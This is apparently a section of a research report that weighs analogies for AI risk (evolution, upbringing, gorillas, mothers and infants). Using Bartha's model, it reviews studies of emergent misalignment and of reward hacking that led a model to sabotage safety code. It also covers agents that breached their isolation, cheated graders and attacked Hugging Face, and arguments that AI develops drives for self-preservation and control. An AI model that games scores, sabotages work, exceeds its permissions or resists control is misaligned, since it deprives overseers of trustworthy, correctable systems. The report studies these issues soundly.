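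The players had particular difficulty understanding that their rule should generalize the facts in both columns. The game may have made the task harder than it is in Bartha's model, because the game's advocate must begin with a general rule for both domains, which is close to Norton's fact of analogy. Bartha's advocate only has to state a connection in the source. Neither experiment measured whether different players settled on the same critical factors, so the results do not answer Easwaran's complaint.

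Judgement has a larger role in ethics, where the connection in the source is often a moral reason. In *The structure of analogical reasoning in bioethics*, Weber and Wang (2023) combine Bartha's model with Hesse's horizontal and vertical relations and with Daniel Steel's work on extending biomedical findings from one population to another. They want to set standards for casuistry, the method of settling a moral question by comparing it with cases that people already agree on. They claim their framework helps people compare conflicting analogies and shows exactly where moral principles enter the reasoning.

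In the United States, for example, people may sell their blood plasma but not their kidneys. An advocate might argue by analogy that kidney sales should be legal too. If plasma sales are acceptable because the seller consents, then consent is the critical factor, and a kidney seller can also consent. If they are acceptable because the body soon replaces the plasma, then the argument has a critical disanalogy, since a kidney does not grow back. Bartha's model requires the two sides to state which reason they rely on, but it does not determine which reason is correct. *The force of dissimilar analogies in bioethics* argues more generally that nobody can select the morally relevant parts of an analogy without moral principles or theories.

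Even where the question is purely factual, the arguer has to know what to look for. *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) presents a related model for policy makers who want to copy a successful programme, and applies it to two well-known failures. One was California's attempt in the 1990s to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller classes. In an experiment in a limited number of Tennessee schools, young children had learned more in smaller classes. California reduced class sizes across the state, so schools had to hire thousands of teachers quickly, many of them not fully qualified.

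An advocate using Bartha's model could have listed qualified teachers as a critical factor. But California had far fewer classes to staff before the policy began, so someone who checked then might have concluded that this factor held. To find the disanalogy, the critic had to ask how the policy itself would affect the supply of teachers, which required knowing how schools recruit.

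## Natural selection and human upbringing as analogies for AI training

Two analogies concern the goals AI systems acquire through training. The first is between training and natural selection, and its conclusion is that AI systems may end up with goals other than the ones their developers trained them to have. The second is between training and the way people learn values as they grow up, and its conclusion is that developers can teach AI systems to share human values.

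Searches found no published application of Bartha's model to analogies about AI, so the analysis in this and the following sections is original to this report. The nearest work is *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which applies Hesse's account of analogy to medicine and machine learning. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* includes "evolutionary process" in a long list of ways people describe AI.

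Both analogies depend on how training works. A chatbot is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of a text, using a huge collection of human writing. They then usually give it tasks and reward good answers with a high score, which is called reinforcement learning. In both stages they adjust the weights by gradient descent. If L measures how badly the network did on some examples, each weight w changes to

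w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is a small positive number. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L rises as w increases, so every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces L. The value of L depends on what the network produces. No term in it refers to what the network wants, if it wants anything.

### Natural selection and what people came to want

The best-known current version of the natural selection analogy is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily, because of the foods they could find. After people invented Oreos and Doritos, the same enjoyment led them to eat badly. Better technology had turned a small difference between what people pursued and what had helped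 their ancestors into a big one.

In his Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book's analogy. Someone who knew only that natural selection had produced humans could hardly have predicted that they would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Likewise, developers who train an AI system cannot predict what it will want long afterwards.

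Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed an earlier form of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for networks that score well, and they ask what happens if it finds a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Natural selection similarly produced human brains, which make plans. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways training can miss what the developers intended. In a failure of outer alignment, the score doesn't capture what the developers want. In a failure of inner alignment, the network acquires an objective that differs from the score, although pursuing it earned good scores in training. Humans are an example of the second failure. Pain makes a child protect her body even if she knows nothing about genes, so it is a much simpler guide than reproductive success.

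| Part of the analogy | Source: natural selection and humans | Target: AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | genes spread if their carriers reproduce, whatever the carriers want | weights change according to the network's outputs, whatever it wants |
| Positive | nobody specified the brain's wiring | nobody specifies the values of the weights |
| Negative | selection changes genes, which influence how a brain learns | training changes the network itself |
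| Negative | nobody supervised the process | developers choose the tasks and can retrain the network |
| Neutral | some drives aided reproduction only in past conditions | some learned aims may fit the developers' wishes only in training |
| Hypothetical | people came to want things other than reproductive success | AI systems will want things other than what developers trained them for? |

The advocate's connection in the source runs from causes to an effect, so this is a predictive association in its causal form. Selection favoured drives for their effects on reproduction. Some drives that had good effects in ancestral conditions have bad ones in others, and conditions then changed faster than selection could respond. This account suggests three critical factors:

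- Selection depended on outward results.
- The drives it favoured tracked reproductive success only in past conditions.
- Nothing in the process could inspect those drives, or correct them quickly when they stopped working.

The first clearly has a counterpart, since L depends on outputs, so the argument passes the overlap test. Whether the second holds for AI systems is an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares think the third also holds, at least for inspection. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they say that engineers know even less about how a network's weights produce its behaviour than biologists know about how DNA produces a person's behaviour.

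*The Selfish Machine* discusses the separate claim that AI systems will share the hunger for power that some people attribute to evolution, and the optimists' answer that AI systems have no reason to develop such drives because they are not products of natural selection. This answer doesn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they predict that AI systems will have unintended wants without predicting which ones.

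### Objections to the comparison with selection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the comparison fails because of how selection shaped the human mind. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he points out that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime, and selection makes a small change to the genes only after that. He calculates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection. Selection had no control over those updates as they happened, so it's not surprising that people came to want things other than what selection favored.

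Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network itself at every step. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer process, but one that Pope cites used only 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one. Other researchers then got about the same performance with almost no inner computation. Yudkowsky has argued that gradient descent is a blunter tool than natural selection, which would make AI systems harder to align. Pope answers in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution's route through the genome was messier.

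Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers also have to prevent fires, but they have nothing to learn from this one. In his view, evolution is no evidence about AI if we know why humans diverged from reproductive success and AI training lacks that mechanism.

In Bartha's terms, Pope is claiming a critical disanalogy, and he is right if the advocate uses the two levels of learning to explain human wants. But similar mismatches occur without two levels of learning. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which on a dark beach is over the sea. Near a lit road, many crawl inland and die. They have had no time to learn, so the mismatch must come from a tendency that selection favoured before there were street lamps. An advocate can therefore leave the two levels out of the explanation and rely only on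 the three factors above.

Pope also denies that modern humans are like an AI system that developers train in one environment and use in another. Each person learns afresh in the modern world, so he regards our ancestors and ourselves as separate "training runs". This seems right about learned tastes, such as a liking for money, but it doesn't apply to the turtles or to the liking for sweetness that babies show from birth. The advocate should therefore rely on innate drives.

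*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* raises a different objection, that people never had a single target to miss. It argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not what selection favours. Selection favoured resistance to malaria in one region and the ability to digest milk in another. But the post accepts a weaker form of the argument from evolution. It also predicts that training an AI system on human values would produce whatever most simply matches those values on the training data. This prediction is very close to the second factor, which needs only a tendency that worked in training and might not work elsewhere.

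The third factor faces the most serious challenge. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that training a model for a task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. It points out that AI training has a breeder, whereas Darwin had to persuade readers that nature could do without one. Breeders look at each generation, decide which animals to keep, and change their minds when they don't like the result.

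Mismatches can still arise when somebody supervises the process, as in breeding. Shepherds bred border collies to chase and gather sheep, and many collies also chase cars. But a shepherd can notice this and train the dog to stop, or breed from a different dog, so the mismatch is much less likely to last. The third factor is therefore critical only to the stronger conclusion, that AI systems will keep their unintended wants despite the developers' efforts.

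### Upbringing as the better source

Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is much more informative about AI training than evolution is. He and Nora Belrose made the optimistic case in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes, who is more pessimistic, says in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

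The argument from human upbringing compares AI training with the ways people influence one another's learning. Parents, schools and governments all try to shape what people value, but they can change only a small part of a person's experience and cannot adjust the brain directly. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data and the rewards, and gradient descent adjusts every weight. If most children acquire roughly the values of the people around them despite the crude methods used to raise them, an AI system should be easier to teach.

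| Part of the analogy | Source: human upbringing | Target: AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | a brain learns from rewards and from errors in its predictions | a network learns from rewards and from errors in its predictions |
| Positive | children learn about values from what people say | networks learn about values from what people write |
| Negative | parents control little of a child's experience | developers control the training data and rewards |
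| Negative | children inherit social drives | a network starts with random weights |
| Neutral | values learned at home mostly carry over to adult life | trained behaviour may or may not carry over to new tasks |
| Hypothetical | most people come to share many of the values they grew up with | AI systems will share the values that developers teach them? |

This is also a causal predictive association, with three candidates for critical factors:

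- Rewards and teaching change the learner.
- Children inherit drives that make them care what other people feel and think of them.
- Values learned in one setting carry over to others.

The parents' lack of control is a preventive cause. People overcome it in the source (human upbringing), and developers largely avoid it in the target (AI training). This difference strengthens the argument, just as ancient Mars's warmth strengthened the argument from Antarctic microbes.

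The first factor has a counterpart in AI training, so this argument passes the overlap test too. The main problem is the second factor, inherited social drives. Some children with kind parents show little concern for others, and twin studies suggest that such callousness is partly inherited. Upbringing therefore seems to depend on drives the child already has. Networks don't inherit these drives, so the argument fails if they are critical. The advocate can reply that a network learns from billions of pages written by people who have them, so it may acquire a substitute before developers begin to teach it values, though whether it does is an open question.

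Critics have also questioned how much control developers have. Pope and Belrose call AI systems "white boxes". *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having a network's weights is far from understanding what goes on inside it, and that research on understanding networks is slow. A reply apparently by Pope, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the piece, says this completely misunderstands the point, because gradient descent uses the exact value of every weight and works whether or not anybody understands them.

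Both sides can be right, because they mean different kinds of access. A developer can use gradient descent to improve a network's answers without knowing why they improve. Parents can use praise in the same way to improve a child's behaviour, though they affect far fewer of its causes. But this kind of access doesn't help a developer find out whether a network has acquired the right values or has only learned to give the right answers. People can also hide a desire for years, so human upbringing, the source domain of the analogy, includes cases in which good behaviour was misleading.

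The post's other objection is that AI developers may be unable to correct their mistakes. They can build theories of how an AI system will behave once it has a real opportunity to act against people, and can test those theories in simulations, but only the real situation shows whether they were right. In the author's view, a mistake at that point would be fatal, so nobody could retrain the system. Parents don't face this problem, because a child who behaves badly when first left alone usually does little damage.

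*Against most AI risk analogies* criticises the selective choice of analogies to evoke a favoured image, for instance by preferring evolution to learning within a lifetime. Listing an analogy's critical factors makes such selection harder, because each side then has to say which facts about AI would count against its own analogy.

### Two experiments on what training teaches

There is now direct evidence about some of these factors. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that such evidence should replace the analogy. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody should use this to estimate the casualties of a particular war when reports from it are available. The post suggests that broad analogies with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little other evidence. This fits Bartha's view that an analogy gives a reason to investigate, and the investigation may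 then make the analogy unnecessary. But the experiments so far concern particular systems and tests, while the disputed conclusions are about more capable systems in situations nobody has observed.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. In a control experiment, the user asked for the same kind of flawed code for a computer security class, and training on these examples produced almost no misaligned answers.

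The control shows that training a network to produce the same kind of output can teach it different things. Both sets of examples taught the model to write flawed code, but only one also taught it hostility towards people. An advocate of the evolution analogy can cite this as evidence that selecting for one behaviour may produce other dispositions. It is weaker evidence on whether *good* training produces bad aims, because the examples that led to hostility were chosen to show an assistant deceiving its users.

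The experiment also gives some support to the comparison with upbringing. A child who helps break into a house learns something different from one who helps a locksmith test the lock, although both may make the same movements. The model seems to have been sensitive to a similar difference. But Betley and colleagues chose every example, and the model still acquired behaviour that none of the examples contained, so controlling the training data does not guarantee control over what a network learns.

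In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study closer to ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program end early so that its tests appear to have passed. The researchers first gave a model documents describing such tricks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where they knew the tricks would work.

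The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of trials. The developers tried to correct this by training it further on conversations. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it had to act on its own.

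The researchers had more success with another remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but its misbehaviour on other tests fell by 75–90%. Parents do something similar when they explain that bluffing is allowed in a card game, and children who learn to bluff at cards don't usually become liars. The result suggests that teaching a network *why* something is acceptable can affect how far the lesson carries over to other situations, as the upbringing analogy would predict.

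For the evolution analogy, the study is evidence that a real scoring system can reward something its designers didn't want, and that this can lead to unwanted dispositions. It also shows that developers can detect and greatly reduce such dispositions, which natural selection could not do for human tastes. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had taught the model the tricks.

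### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

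The agents were working on hacking exercises. Each had instructions to use a particular weakness in a program, but the exercises' designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken that way. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one agent refused to join.

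To study the agents' motives, the investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. One agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| learning about or gaining access to the program that scored the exercises | 97 |
| finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| obtaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
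| helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but most of the agents clearly pursued a passing score, even if it meant ignoring their instructions.

Most people care about things other than how many descendants they have. If they resembled these agents, they would care about that number above all else and would cheat to increase it. The agents' focus on the score looks more like a failure of outer alignment, in which a system pursues the measure at the expense of what its developers intended. The incident therefore supports the worry that training can go wrong, but it gives little support to the particular mechanism in the evolution analogy.

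Some of the agents' other behaviour fits that mechanism better. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. One of OpenAI's researchers noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. If so, a tendency that earned rewards in training led them to give up their scores in new conditions. This would parallel the human taste for sugar, but the investigators could not test the explanation because the effects of training were outside the scope OpenAI had agreed to.

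The incident also bears on Pope's objection about the two levels. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and some agents passed on what they knew when their runs were about to end. Pope attributes humanity's rapid progress to a similar change, when people began to hand down knowledge that had previously died with each generation. The agents did this for only a few days, and they passed on methods for cheating, so this falls far short of the billionfold difference in his argument. Still, developers can no longer assume that little happens between weight updates.

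For the upbringing analogy, the incident is evidence that trained restraint may not carry over to a new setting. The agents sometimes wrote that an action would be unethical, but this rarely stopped them from taking part in the attack. In one case, it did stop them from contacting the owner of some data under a pretext. However, Greenblatt writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they went to great lengths to deceive the scoring program.

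The evidence has important gaps. The investigators could not run the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read the transcripts. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained about this and about OpenAI's power to remove material from the report. One reader also argued that the impossible exercises were themselves a significant cause, since an agent that is certain to fail has nothing to lose by cheating. Without experiments that vary the exercises and the training, nobody can say how much each contributed.

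### Which factors are still in dispute

The evidence leaves the candidate factors in these positions:

| Analogy | Candidate critical factor | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | outward results decide what spreads | known to hold |
| Selection | drives worked only in past conditions | some evidence for it |
| Selection | nothing could inspect or quickly correct the drives | disputed |
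| Upbringing | rewards and teaching change the learner | known to hold |
| Upbringing | the learner inherits social drives | not inherited, but a substitute is possible |
| Upbringing | values carry over to new settings | evidence on both sides |

The evolution analogy passes if its conclusion is only that training may give AI systems aims their developers did not intend. The first factor holds and the second has some support. The third is not critical to this conclusion, as the collies show. The analogy fails if an advocate explains human wants by the two levels of evolution, because ordinary training lacks the long, unsupervised inner process that this explanation requires.

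Yudkowsky and Soares need more than the modest conclusion. They think the unintended aims would survive until AI systems were powerful enough to kill everyone, and this does depend on the third factor. Developers can inspect and correct their systems to some extent, so the analogy fails if the factor is a complete inability to do so. A fairer version of the factor is an inability to find and correct the important mistakes in time, and whether developers have that inability is still disputed. Anthropic's researchers reduced the misbehaviour they had found, but their first attempt left some of it in place when the model acted on its own.

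The upbringing analogy also passes with a modest conclusion, that developers may be able to teach an AI system values that carry over to new tasks. This is compatible with the modest conclusion about selection, since both are only about what may happen. Pope and Belrose's claim that AI is *easy* to control depends on the inherited drives. Finer control over rewards and data is an advantage only if the network has something with the same effect as those drives, and good answers in conversation can't establish that it does. Better evidence would come from long tasks in which the network could get a higher score by harming someone and had no reason to expect anyone to check.

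## Gorillas and infants as analogies for control of a more intelligent AI

The analogies with natural selection and upbringing concern what an AI system will want. Two others concern what happens to people if such a system becomes more intelligent than they are. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares our position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on human decisions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares our position to that of a baby whose mother is more intelligent and cares about the baby.

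### Russell's gorilla problem

Russell calls his comparison the gorilla problem. In a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He returned to the comparison in a podcast interview, which Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) dates to 4 December 2025. According to the summary in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he called intelligence "the single most important factor to control planet Earth".

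| Part of the analogy | Source: gorillas and humans | Target: humans and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human lineage | people are building AI systems |
| Positive | humans build on the knowledge of earlier generations | AI systems learn from centuries of human writing |
| Negative | nobody designed humans | developers choose how to train AI systems |
| Neutral | humans became far more intelligent than gorillas | AI systems may become far more intelligent than people |
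| Neutral | humans want land that gorillas need | AI systems may want things that people need |
| Hypothetical | gorillas' survival depends on what humans decide | human survival will depend on what AI systems decide? |

The last row is about dependence rather than extinction. Information Matters recounts that mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s and that conservation has since raised their number to around 1,000. Human decisions account for both the decline and the recovery, so someone who concludes from the gorillas that AI would wipe people out needs a further reason to expect the worse outcome.

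### Intelligence as a sign of control and as a cause of it

The simplest connection an advocate could state is a correlation. GZERO Media (2025) reports Hinton's observation that smarter things tend to be in charge of dumber things. But Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a counterexample in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice.

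Humans dominate thousands of less intelligent species, but these cases are closer to one instance than to thousands because the dominant party is always the same. An advocate who cites them therefore can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of other traits peculiar to humans, such as speech or the use of fire. That would require a second species that gained control over others through its intelligence, and there isn't one.

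A causal claim looks more promising. Campanella (2024) says that humans developed much bigger brains and that this led to effective world domination. This account is missing something, because people with brains about as big as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time gorillas seem to have been in little danger from them. The danger came with guns, logging and the spread of farms.

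Carlsmith attributes human power to mental abilities that people use together with the culture and technology they inherit. He notes that a single human with no education or equipment would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This suggests three critical factors:

- Humans plan, learn and communicate much better than gorillas.
- They cooperate in large groups and add to the tools and knowledge they inherit.
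- They use land and animals in ways that conflict with what gorillas need.

The chimpanzees and mice are no longer a counterexample, because chimpanzees have very little of the second factor.

For AI, the first factor is only an assumption, since Russell's conclusion is about systems that nobody has built yet. The second already has a partial counterpart, because AI systems learn from the written record of human culture, and hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. The argument therefore passes the overlap test. But these agents ran on computers that people build, power and repair, whereas humans never relied on gorillas for food or tools. As long as AI systems need people in this way, they are in a weaker position than humans were, though robots that could maintain a power station would remove this difference.

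The third factor is unknown. Farmers who cleared forests weren't trying to control gorillas, so a competing use for the same land was enough to cause conflict in the source, even without hostility. Hinton has a separate argument for expecting conflict with AI. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton thinks intelligent agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. An agent must continue to exist to achieve anything, which Hinton compares to having to get to an airport before traveling to America.

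This argument depends on how planning works, not on the analogy with gorillas. The incentive is strongest for systems with ambitious, long-term goals, because a system whose task takes an hour gains little from controlling a power station.

### Whether it matters that gorillas did not design humans

Carlsmith considers another difference more important than the point about mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people can control many aspects of how they build AI systems. Gorillas did nothing to steer human evolution either.

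Careful design might stop a more intelligent party from taking control. This possible preventive cause was absent from the gorilla case, the source of the analogy, so the difference weakens the argument. It is a critical disanalogy only if careful design would have protected the gorillas.

Designing something does not guarantee control over it. In the 1950s, scientists in Brazil crossed African honeybees with European ones to get bees that produced more honey in the tropics. Some swarms escaped in 1957, and their aggressive descendants spread as far as the United States. The breeders had chosen the parents and knew what they wanted, but they couldn't get the escaped bees back. Bees are much less intelligent than people, so the breeders had an easier task than developers would have with an AI more intelligent than themselves. But developers can test a system many times before they release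 it, and they have a stronger motive to be careful.

Carlsmith himself leaves open whether our control over the process will be adequate. The experiments on training also give reason for doubt, since developers have chosen every training example and still produced behaviour they didn't choose. Nobody yet knows whether design is effective enough to defeat the argument, and the conclusion remains plausible.

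Russell doesn't treat the outcome as settled either. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says that if people work out how to build safety into AI systems from the beginning, they could perhaps coexist with them indefinitely. He worries that developers may build systems they can't control before anyone has worked out how to control them, and most of the people he talks to think it is already too late to avoid this. We can't use the gorilla analogy to judge whether they are right, because gorillas never worked on how to control a more intelligent species.

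### Hinton's mother and infant

Hinton presented his alternative in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan, CNN) reports his claim that the only model we have of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI models, but admitted that it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically.

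Hinton gave a fuller account in an interview that December, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He says that evolution put a huge amount of work into letting the baby control the mother. She can't bear the sound of its crying, hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she cares about it. This is a causal connection in the source domain, so the argument satisfies Bartha's requirement of prior association.

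Hinton is wrong that an infant's control of its mother is the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* makes infected rats less afraid of cats, which helps it reach the cats it needs to reproduce. But this example would not help his argument, since the parasite's control harms the rat and people have no comparable way to act on an AI system's workings.

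"Control" also overstates what a baby has. It can get its mother to feed it, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated. The source therefore supports a conclusion about safety better than one about control. Babies have little agency, which is one reason the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects the comparison. Egan reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is about whether this kind of safety is enough, and it leaves open whether a caring AI would keep people safe.

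The critical factor is the mother's caring drive. An infant with an indifferent mother can go hungry however loudly it cries. Some mothers do abandon or harm their infants, so the connection is a strong tendency with exceptions.

Stating this factor also separates it from other features that the word "maternal" suggests. TechCentral.ie (2026) objects that the metaphor is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Fathers and adoptive parents care for infants too, so neither sex nor pregnancy is critical, and an advocate can drop both without weakening the argument. Adoption also shows that the drive can work without kinship, although kinship helps to explain why the drive evolved.

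### Whether an AI system could have the drive

The philosopher Paul Thagard claims that there is a critical disanalogy because, in TechCentral.ie's summary, human maternal instincts are bound up with chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, which AI systems lack. This difference would defeat the argument if the chemistry itself kept infants safe, but the infant depends on its mother reliably protecting it. If something other than hormones had the same effect on an AI system's choices, the lack of hormones would make no difference to the people it protected.

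Other critics, in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, agree with Thagard's conclusion but think the problem goes beyond biochemistry. They argue that AI cannot have emotional intelligence, partly because simulated emotion is strategic. This objection is more serious for Hinton. If an AI system's kindness serves some other goal, it may end when that goal no longer requires it, just as a nurse who is kind only to get a good reference may stop being kind once she has it.

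Hinton expects real care to last even if the system can rewrite its own code. He compares this to mothers being asked whether they would like to turn off their maternal instincts, and thinks most would say no because they know it would be bad for the baby. The reasoning is sound within limits, since someone who cares about a child will judge a proposed change partly by its effect on the child. But no mother has ever had that choice, so her answer doesn't show what she would do after months of poor sleep. The reasoning also covers only deliberate changes, and a system that keeps learning might gradually lose its concern for people without deciding to.

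*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies this second danger in a small simulated world. People become thirsty and ask a neural network for water, which it must bring within two steps. The network can also earn rewards by working on its own task, and sometimes the water is poisoned and needs replacing. Balogh first proves that a network learns nothing about care if neither its objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the people. Relabelling the harmful outcomes as harmless would not change such a network's training, so care has to come from outside its own objective.

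Balogh gives the network a fixed list of harms, a learned score for how acceptable each action is, and a veto. If any available action scores at least 0.5, the network may not choose one that scores below 0.5. He prefers a veto to weighing care against reward because a large enough reward would outweigh care. Suppose bringing water to a thirsty person is worth 3 to the network and has an acceptability of 1, while the network's own task has an acceptability of 0.2. If the network multiplied value by acceptability, it would leave the person thirsty once its own task was worth more than 15, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. Under the veto, it brings the water no matter how much the task is worth.

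In 486 test episodes, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm, even after further learning. This shows that a judgement about harm can survive further learning in a world small enough to describe with 27 roles. It gives less support to Hinton's main hope, which is that an AI would protect people by choice, as a mother protects her child. The protection stops the network from unlearning the judgement, and Balogh has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep that protection.

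### Supporting an aim and supporting a forecast

The caring drive has an unusual status in the target. For systems more intelligent than people, it is neither present nor absent, because the systems don't exist. Hinton is proposing that someone should build it. Whether its absence today matters depends on which of two conclusions an advocate draws:

| Conclusion | What it relies on in the source | Position in the target |
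|---|---|---|
| Forecast: AI systems will care for people | a long process of selection gave mothers the drive | no comparable process has taken place |
| Aim: it is worth trying to build AI systems that care for people | the drive, once present, keeps a weaker party safe | developers might be able to build a counterpart |

The forecast has a critical disanalogy. On Hinton's own account, mothers care because evolution did a huge amount of work to make them care, so the analogy gives no reason to expect care from an AI if nobody has done similar work on it. Balogh reports that when an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". AI systems might still pick up some concern for people from human writing, but that possibility comes from the comparison with upbringing, and the comparison with mothers doesn't support it.

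The same absence doesn't count against the aim. Suppose the car seller's engine is worn out. The neighbour's engine was worn out too, but the neighbour replaced it and then sold the car for £6,000. The seller has no reason to expect £6,000 for the car as it is, but has a reason to find out what a new engine would cost.

An aim also needs other kinds of support. The seller must be able to get an engine, and the engine must cost less than it adds to the price. The analogy with mothers shows that a more intelligent party can protect a less intelligent one for years while sacrificing a great deal, but it doesn't show how to produce such a party. news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that in October 2026 Hinton suggested choosing training data more carefully and showing AI systems no bad behaviour until they have learned enough about good behaviour to recognize it. This is advice about raising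 a child, applied to an AI system, so the evidence for it has to come from research on training.

Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a different aim at the same conference. He said it would be smarter to build collaborative relationships between people and AI than to instil human values. The gorilla problem suggests a third aim, which is not to build such systems, or not yet. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*, Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but argues that more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful. His analogy is therefore partly a plan in case a ban fails.

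The two analogies are compatible. An infant depends on its mother even more completely than gorillas depend on humans, so Hinton accepts Russell's conclusion about dependence and asks how people could be safe anyway. Mountain gorillas recovered because some people cared about them, which gives Hinton some support. But their recovery also shows how unreliable such care can be when the weaker party has no part in producing it.

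### From plausible to probable

Hinton often says there is a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but neither analogy yields such a figure. In Vienna in October 2026, he said he uses the number to convey that the possibility is serious and that people will probably be all right if they do the right thing. This use of the number is close to Bartha's notion of plausibility.

Carlsmith tries to reach a real probability, and he does it by leaving the comparison with other species behind as "suggestive, but far from airtight". He divides the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070, and assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

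1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and understand power.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would.
4. Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power and cause great damage.
5. This grows until people have permanently lost power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

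In 2021 he put the combined probability at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. In a long argument of this kind, small changes in the probability of each step can greatly change the combined probability. Six steps with a probability of 0.6 each give just under 5%, and raising each to 0.7 gives almost 12%.

The gorilla case bears mainly on the fifth claim, and only weakly, since the humans who displaced gorillas had no designers trying to stop them. To make Russell's conclusion probable, an advocate would need evidence that a more intelligent system tends to escape control even when its makers have prepared for it. Researchers can look for such evidence on a small scale by having a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one and measuring how often the stronger one gets away with breaking the rules. If it did so more often as the gap in ability grew, despite improvements in supervision,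 the generalization behind the gorilla problem would have support from cases that involve designers.

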